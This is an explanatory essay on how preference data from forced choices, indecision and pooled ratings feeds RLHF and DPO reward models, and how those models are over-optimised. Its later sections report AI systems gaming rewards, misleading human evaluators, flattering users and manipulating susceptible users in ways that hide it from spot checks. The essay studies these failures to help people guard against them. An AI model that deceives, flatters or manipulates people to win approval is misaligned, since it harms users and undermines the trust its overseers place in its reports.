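Suppose a participant begins by weighing life years, waiting time and dependants, but by the fourth session always picks the patient who would gain more years of life. She may have decided on reflection that nothing else should count, or she may be bored and want a quick way to get through 60 questions. She would choose the same patients in either case, so the assistant can't learn which explanation is right from more choices of this kind.

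Keswani and colleagues raise both possibilities for the two groups that came to rely on fewer features. Mental fatigue within a session seems a less likely explanation if people recovered during the two days between sessions, but boredom with the whole task could last. People in the groups with unstable answers may not have formed a view yet, or they may treat every case as a new problem because so much is at stake.

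The explanation determines how an analyst should fit the model. If people have reflected, it makes sense to give more weight to their recent answers. If they have been careless, it is better to use all the answers and allow for errors. Using the wrong method can do harm. For a participant who moved from favouring dependants to favouring life years, pooling all her answers could produce a compromise that she never held at any time. (Which version of her a system should follow is a further question.)

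Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. A simple test would be to show a participant her first and latest answers to the same case and ask which one she stands by and why. Her explanation might be inaccurate, but if she says "I stopped reading the other lines", she gives researchers information they couldn't get from her choices alone.

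Boerstler and colleagues also mention that a person may have no preference between two patients and pick one just to get to the next question. Her answers would then be unstable even though her view had never changed. To detect this, the analyst has to let her decline to choose.

### Forced choices in the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known collection of forced moral choices. Visitors to a website saw two possible outcomes of a self-driving car crash and clicked on the one they preferred. In one example, the car could kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers. Visitors made 39.6 million of these choices, in sessions of 13. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, gender and social status. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also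 preferred to spare women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

A visitor who thought that gender should make no difference couldn't say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered by randomly assigning about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a survey. In one version, people had to say whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. The other version also let people answer that the car should treat both equally, and 97.9% chose that answer.

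These results are compatible if most people in the first group thought the two answers were about equally bad and broke the tie the same way. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, so it converts 87.7% into log-odds of about 2, as if people clearly valued women's lives more.

The wording explains some of the difference. Awad and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray's second study used a third answer in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Support for equal treatment was still 92.6% for gender, but 53.1% of people now preferred to spare those who obeyed the law over those who broke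 it.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who could set a slider for each factor after making their 13 choices. The middle position meant equal treatment. The strong preferences from the forced choices, such as saving more people and saving the young, appeared on the sliders too. For gender and fitness, where the forced choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. The two measures clearly conflicted only on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in their choices but mostly set the slider to equal treatment. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices, which may have made the two measures look more alike.

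So forced choices probably exaggerate weak preferences, but they don't seem to create all the strong ones. Whether people prefer to save the young is still in dispute. About 80% of the participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas slider users tended to favour the young. That study asked about a general policy, while the slider users had just judged 13 particular accidents.

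An equal-treatment answer also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it mainly expresses impartiality, which rules out certain reasons for acting but doesn't determine which action to take. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. Choosing at random and always staying on course are both impartial, but only choosing at random gives the two people an equal chance of being spared. In their study, people found staying on course more attractive than random choice.

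### Why people would rather toss a coin

When people are allowed not to choose, the obvious way to count "I can't choose" is as half a vote for each option. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also ask for a coin toss, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

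In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes. In the other group, the figure was 89% without the coin tosses and 77% with each toss counted as half a vote for both patients, so neither method reproduced the forced result. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who asked for a coin toss would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, which suggests that they were leaning one way but didn't want to decide on that basis.

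McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most tossed a coin when that was an option. A system trained on the forced answers would learn to disadvantage anyone who drinks slightly more, which few of these people wanted.

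They considered five conditions under which a person might ask for a coin toss:

- The patients seem about equally deserving.
- One patient seems much more deserving than the other.
- Neither patient seems deserving enough.
- Both patients seem very deserving.
- Neither patient is better in every respect.

Each condition has its own model, in which the three possible answers have scores and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. In the model for equally deserving patients, choosing A scores u(A) − u(B), choosing B scores u(B) − u(A), and the coin toss scores a constant λ. If u(A) exceeds u(B) by 0.5 and λ is 1, a person asks for a coin toss 55% of the time, chooses A 33% of the time and chooses B 12% of the time. If the difference is 3, they choose A 88% of the time.

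McElfresh and colleagues fitted these models to a larger survey with 40 questions per person. Among the 106 people analysed who had used the coin at least once, the model for equally deserving patients fitted best for 29, the model for two very deserving patients for 22, and the model for one patient being much more deserving for 11. The model for the last condition in the list didn't fit best for anyone. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people hesitate, was best for 30. Many individual results could be wrong because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers and tested on another 20. But the survey gives little support to the common assumption that indecision always means the options are about equal.

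### Priorities about a whole rule

Sometimes a person can't answer a question about one case because what she wants depends on the other cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies people who have several priorities for how an automated system should decide. Some priorities, such as saving the most lives, apply to each case separately, while others, such as giving groups their fair share, apply only to the system's decisions as a whole.

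Suppose a woman is setting the rule for who gets two food parcels, one on Monday and one on Friday. Each can go to her brother or to a stranger. She gives a weight of 0.9 to equality, which here means one parcel each, and 0.1 to helping her family.

| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to her brother | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

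A program prompts her to choose whether her brother or the stranger should get Monday's parcel, without specifying who will get Friday's. For an equal split, Monday's parcel should go to whoever doesn't get Friday's. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, equality gives her no reason to choose either person, and only her slight preference for family is left. She therefore chooses her brother, and does the same for Friday's parcel. The program infers that he should get both, although she would much prefer one each.

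Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority balances out like this in every question, its weight can't be inferred from the answers. A person who gives equality a weight of 0.9 and one who gives it no weight would choose the same way, apart from how consistently they answer, so repeating the questions doesn't help.

If a priority only partly cancels out, the program can misread it instead. Suppose she wants her brother to receive 60% of the food and the stranger 40%, and measures how bad a rule is by adding up the squared differences from these targets. Giving each of them one parcel scores 0.02, giving both to her brother scores 0.32, and giving both to the stranger scores 0.72. If the stranger gets Friday's parcel, giving Monday's to her brother lowers the score by 0.70. If her brother gets Friday's, giving Monday's to the stranger lowers it by only 0.30. On balance she answers "my brother"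 both times, so the program gives him all the food even though she wanted a 60–40 split.

These results depend on how people handle the missing information. Someone who assumes that Friday's parcel will go to her brother would answer differently. The program could avoid this difficulty and still use a binary question, such as "Should your brother get both parcels, or should each of them get one?" This is easy with two parcels, but with thousands of kidneys, the program would have to describe the overall results of two policies, which people may find harder to judge than two patients.

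### Conflict between priorities

Even when every priority applies to single cases, two of them can strongly favor opposite choices. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers. They distinguish this conflict from indifference, as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish indifference from conflict because it uses only the difference between the options' scores. Suppose the considerations in favour of the strangers add up to 0.50 and those in favour of the mother to 0.45, while those for the sandwich and the bag add up to 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the model predicts the same nearly even split. Flanigan and Si keep the two sums separate, so that a person is indifferent when both are small and conflicted when both are large and nearly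 equal.

People do seem to experience this conflict. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews described earlier for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult. Eighteen of the interviews contained at least one such sign. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

When an undecided person has to answer anyway, her answer may depend on something unrelated to the balance of her priorities. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people choosing among candidates with five features. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority or picked the candidate most like themselves. A program that assumed their answers followed the ordinary Bradley–Terry model misestimated the weights they gave the features by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. On average this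 did little harm, with a loss in utility of at most 2.6% of the difference between the best and worst choices. In the worst cases, the loss was between 17 and 39% of the largest such difference.

The simulated people did much better when they could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%. It was 1.2% when people had to choose and resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 1.8% when the program threw away undecided answers. Letting people say whether they were in conflict or indifferent made almost no difference. Undecided answers help because they are precise. When the traveller picks the train, the assistant gets only a lower bound on L, the utility of arriving late. If she says the tickets are about equally good, it learns that L is close to the connection's 0.70 chance of success.

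The size of this gain depends on two favourable assumptions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people may say they are undecided to save effort. The program also used a correct model of what indecision meant. But some of McElfresh and colleagues' participants seemed to ask for a coin toss when one patient was much more deserving, and the program would wrongly record them as seeing the two patients as nearly equal.

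Asking people why they can't choose could prevent some of these mistakes. Flanigan and Si suggest that people first describe their priorities in words and the program then use comparisons to estimate the weights. The woman with the food parcels could say at the start that each person should get one. The program would then ask her about both days together.

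## What goes wrong when an AI system is trained on binary answers?

Developers of robots and language models turn people's answers into a reward function, then train the system to score as high as possible on it. If the function scores a behaviour too highly, training makes that behaviour more common.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train language models to summarise posts from the website Reddit:

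1. People read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.
2. The researchers trained a reward model, which is a second language model that reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number. They adjusted it until the differences between its numbers predicted people's choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The summarising model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of summary more probable.

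In the last step, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. The full reward for summary y of post x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give the summary. If β is 0.5 and training has made a summary ten times as probable, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15. It discourages the model from writing the same kind of summary every time, and from writing summaries unlike any that the reward model saw in training.

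Christiano, Leike and colleagues had earlier shown in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the approach could work with modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the training data. They ranked four to nine replies at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

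| Work | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Nearly matched training on the true score for robots, with mixed results for games |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | People preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 prompts, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs | People preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion |

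Developers still use comparisons but now combine them with other signals. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes using fixed rules to check answers to mathematics and programming problems and, for more general requests, reward models trained on preferences. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its rewards for ChatGPT take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

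### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can leave out the separate reward model. They started from the same goal of a high average reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible model for this goal has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

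r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it covers every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out of that difference. The log-odds that a person chooses y₁ over y₂ are then

β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)].

The developer can therefore adjust the language model directly until this expression predicts people's choices. Suppose β is 0.5 and people choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. The model fits those choices perfectly when training has raised the probability of A relative to B by a factor of 9^(1/0.5) = 81.

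In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summaries, short dialogues and sentiment control. But like reinforcement learning, it can't determine from comparisons within each prompt whether a good poem is worth more than good code, and unanimous answers still push the fitted gap between two replies towards infinity.

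### Judging a reply by its appearance

In a bound query, the traveller sees what can happen and how likely each outcome is. Raters in RLHF usually see only a piece of text or a video. If a company trained the travel assistant this way, a rater might compare a message recommending the train with one recommending the connection. The rater wouldn't know that the connection has a 0.70 chance of working, or that the traveller is going to a short wedding, unless the messages included these facts. The rater's choice would depend on their guesses about them and their taste in prose, as well as any view about lateness.

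The rater is also seldom the person the reply is for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters hadn't written the prompts and could misunderstand what the user wanted. At first they had raters mark potentially harmful replies, but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the replies.

The instructions given to raters can introduce a further gap between their answers and the values researchers care about. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims. In the final evaluations, raters were told to put first truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers described as what they really cared about. The training answers therefore expressed different priorities from the researchers' own. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed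 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how best to collect feedback on highly subjective values.

### Do people judge results or decisions?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Suppose a delivery van pays $1 for every move and earns $50 when it reaches its destination. One clip shows the van making two moves towards the destination, and another shows two moves away. Both clips total −$2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would surely prefer the first.

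Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip's regret, meaning how far the van's moves fall short of the best possible ones. When moves have certain results,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most the van can still earn from a given position. If it starts six moves away, V(start) is 50 − 6 = 44. After two moves towards the destination, V(end) is 46 and the regret is 44 − (−2 + 46) = 0. After two moves away, V(end) is 42 and the regret is 4.

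The test compared the regret model with the total reward model on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. The advantage was modest, and neither model predicted individual answers well. But reward functions fitted with the regret model tended to produce better driving.

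Whether raters judge results or decisions matters most when luck is involved. Suppose a rater watches one traveller take the tight connection and arrive on time, and another take the late train. A rater who judges results will prefer the connection whatever the utility of lateness, L, but one who judges decisions will consider whether a 0.70 chance was worth taking, so their answer puts a bound on L. Knox and colleagues make the general point that error-free judgments of results reveal only an ordinal utility function, while judgments of decisions can reveal a cardinal one. Judging decisions requires raters to know the odds and recognise a good decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task.

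Treating answers as judgments of total reward can also leave it unclear whether the system should ever finish its task. If two clips are equally long, adding $2 to the reward for every move doesn't change which clip has the higher total. The answers therefore fit a van that pays $1 per move and a van that earns $1 per move equally well, but the van that earns $1 does best by driving forever.

Many developers may be doing little harm by using the wrong model of how people answer preference questions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when people judge decisions but the algorithm treats their answers as judgments of total reward. The learned score then measures how far each move falls short of the best one. The best move in every position scores zero and all others score less, so maximising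 the score still produces the right behaviour. The danger is that estimation errors can give a positive total to a series of moves that returns to its starting point, and the system can then raise its score by repeating that loop.

The two models mostly coincide when a language model writes a single reply, but they could diverge as developers train systems on longer tasks. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) already proposes a regret-based alternative to DPO, on the grounds that people compare a reply with better ones they can imagine.

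Another approach is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that training people to apply a preference model made their answers fit it more closely, for both preference models tested. Rewording the question had a smaller and less reliable effect. On a new task, the benefit of training disappeared for one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed that people's beliefs about the system also affect their answers. For example, a rater who expects a robot to become skilful might approve of a risky shortcut that a clumsy robot should avoid.

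### Optimising an imperfect reward model

Even if raters judge well, a reward model only approximates their judgments. Suppose its score for each reply is the reply's true value plus an independent error, and that the values and errors follow bell curves of equal width. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, with error making up the other point. Choosing replies with higher scores therefore also favors replies with larger errors.

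Some of a reward model's errors are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a system with this reward model therefore favours longer summaries than people want.

If the errors were independent and bell-shaped, the true value would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. In practice, optimising harder for the score can lower the true value, which is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models, each optimised more strongly for an early reward model's score. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people rejected.

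In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

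They measured the amount of optimisation by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n sampling this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The true gain peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance it is back to zero, so the replies are no better than before any optimisation. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve.

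More comparisons help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number from 600 to 300,000, again with a large model in place of people. The highest true gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is only 40% higher at 300,000 comparisons than at 600, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion. A logarithmic curve fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but a straight line fitted far worse.

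The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels. They advise letting the permitted KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. However, random noise doesn't reproduce the mistakes of people who tire or consistently overlook the same flaw. The experiments also used the gold model to find each peak, so a developer without one has to keep asking people whether the replies are still improving.

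Developers have several partial remedies:

- **Penalising divergence.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping early. It didn't produce a better gold score at any given distance from the original model, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings.
- **Collecting new comparisons during training.** When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons let people correct such behaviour as it appears.
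- **Combining several reward models.** Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that this reduces over-optimisation. It can't remove an error that all the models share.

Skipping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO-like methods too, based on GPT-4's judgments of the replies. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

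### What the reward leaves out

A reward function may be accurate about everything it includes and still omit something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100.

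Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and no amount can fall below zero. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, optimisation could proceed like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
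| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer would be pleased with the first half of the process, but in the second half the reward keeps rising while the true utility falls below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum, because lowering it always frees some resources for the attributes that are included. There is no limit to how large the loss can be if, roughly, the omitted attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for unlimited losses. The theorem doesn't apply when preserving an omitted attribute takes no resources, or when the system stops optimising early.

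Ouyang and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. After training on human comparisons, their models became worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, which the comparisons did little to reward. Mixing in some of the original training greatly reduced the losses, and raters liked the replies just as much. The researchers could correct the losses because they had tests for those abilities. A value missing from the comparisons can also deteriorate, and nobody will notice unless they measure it.

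Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend handling omissions that nobody has spotted yet by updating the reward as the situation changes. In the example, the designer could pause midway, notice that diversity is falling and add it to the reward. They also argue that their results support limiting a system's side effects, which would protect things the designer forgot to mention.

### When raters see only part of what happened

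Some attributes are missing from raters' answers because raters can't see them. The original reward functions for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots penalised large forces in the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because the forces aren't visible in a video, so no number of comparisons could have taught the system to avoid large ones.

Hidden information becomes more dangerous when the system affects what raters see. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the same research described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made it appear to be holding the object.

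The travel assistant could go wrong in the same way without a camera. Suppose one version books the right ticket 80% of the time and reports its mistakes, while another books the right ticket 70% of the time and never mentions a mistake. Raters who read only the assistant's messages will probably prefer the second version, even though it is worse.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 for programming problems. The researchers hadn't trained the models to deceive anyone. Rewarding approval was enough to make the answers misleading, because persuading a hurried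 judge was apparently easier than solving the problem.

Giving raters more time and information would help, and so would testing results directly, for example by running a program. Stiennon and colleagues suggest training other AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work, but people would then need some way to tell whether those systems' advice is accurate.

### Flattery

Raters may also reward a reply because it agrees with them or praises them, even when no information is hidden from them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed a published set of human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake above a correct one.

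In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model praised users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. (A thumbs-up is a rating, not a comparison, but it too measures immediate approval.)

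The warning signs were weak because the usual tests also relied on approval. Users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

The problem extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In the paper's experiments, participants discussed personal conflicts with a model. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the replies as better and trusted the model more. Training on more comparisons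 from these participants would therefore have strengthened the flattery.

Using raters who aren't part of the conversation might help, since they have less reason to enjoy the compliments. But they may also know less about the user's situation and so fail to notice when the user is wrong.

### Changing the preferences that set the score

A system that interacts with someone for months could raise its score by changing what that person wants. Suppose a traveller values arriving on time at 1 and arriving late at 0.2, and half her trips end late. Her average satisfaction is 0.6. The assistant could raise it to 0.9 by cutting late arrivals to one trip in eight. It could also raise it to 0.9 by repeatedly remarking that experienced travellers don't fuss about delays, until she values a late arrival at 0.8. A reward based on her latest answers would be the same in both cases, even though in the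 second she would still arrive late on half her trips.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard methods assume fixed preferences, and may therefore reward a system for influencing people's preferences. Forbidding all influence isn't a good solution, because a useful assistant also changes people's preferences when it tells them something new. The paper compares eight ways to define what the system should aim for when preferences change, and finds that each one either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

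The best evidence that training can produce such behaviour comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were open to it, even when they were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed it. Adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad replies each helped in some cases, but in others only made the manipulation subtler.

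## What is lost when many people's answers are pooled?

Suppose a travel company must send tickets to all its customers the same way, either through an app (A) or by text message (B). Sixty per cent of customers prefer A by 0.1 units of utility because it looks neater. The other 40% prefer B by 1 unit because their phones can't run the app. If everyone answers one binary query without error, A wins by 60 to 40. But B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

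Errors in people's answers can make the vote more informative. Suppose the log-odds of each answer are β times the gap in utility, so a larger β means more careful answers. If β is 1, people who slightly prefer A answer almost at random, and A gets only 42% of the votes. A wins a majority once β is above about 16.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The figure of 0.34 depends on treating a unit of utility as the same for everyone. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't justify this, because it leaves the zero point and unit of each person's utility function arbitrary. We could divide the second group's utilities by 20 without changing any of their answers to lottery questions. Their preference for B would then count as 0.05, and A's average would be higher by 0.04. As *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) points out, the theorem's account of personal preference doesn't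 depend on comparisons between people.

Comparing different people's utilities can still be meaningful. Most of us would say that one person being unable to open a ticket is worse than another having to look at an ugly one. But a designer who wants to average utilities has to choose a rule for putting them on a common scale. One common rule sets everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, which treats someone facing a disaster the same as someone facing a nuisance. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest improvement a person can notice as the unit. A Bradley–Terry model with the same β for everyone does something similar, since it measures gaps in utility by how reliably people choose between options. It therefore gives careful Anna's mild preference as much weight as careless Ben's strong one.

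Scholars also disagree about what the sum would measure. John Harsanyi claimed that two of his theorems justify utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total or average well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that, although Harsanyi may have shown overall good to be a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, he never connected these utilities to well-being. Greaves describes this objection and defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

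### A reward function as an election

Developers who pool people's answers usually fit a single reward function to them, but the answers may depend on "hidden context" that the data don't record, such as who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in this case, if raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count. This is a score used in voting, equal to the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

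The Bradley–Terry fit matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, so options that win more often get higher scores.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equal-sized groups of people who read summaries. The Borda counts here assume error-free answers, with ties counted as half a win.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
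|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The medium summary wins, although it has the lowest average utility and nobody likes it much. If people answer with Bradley–Terry noise and β = 1, it still wins, but with only 50.3% of its comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda favours broadly acceptable options over ones that some people love and others hate. A broadly acceptable option can be a good compromise or a bland one.

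Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which strong preferences get too little weight. A chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may miss money they need. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

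An option's Borda count also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the travel company adds option C, the same text message as B but with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B to C, and the 60% who like the app still put it first. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the fitted reward ranks B first. B also has the higher average utility, but this match is luck, since adding a slightly worse version of the app would have helped A instead.

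A beats both other options head to head but still comes second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also mentions this known weakness of Borda. If developers replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the reward, as Halpern and colleagues say many do, A would come first again. The app's supporters could also put A back in first place by lying. If they all said they preferred the misspelt message to the correct one, B's average would fall to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have such an incentive to misreport.

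The list of answers being compared can also affect how real opinions are ranked. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136, and more data wouldn't remove this problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden differences by giving each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They tested this on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model's data did not show which was which. In one version, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture.

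They then judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The best cautious model did so 13% of the time and identified helpful replies about as well. However, the method assumes that the scores of two replies vary independently. That is false in the summary example, where the same people love long summaries and dislike short ones.

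### How much average utility can be lost

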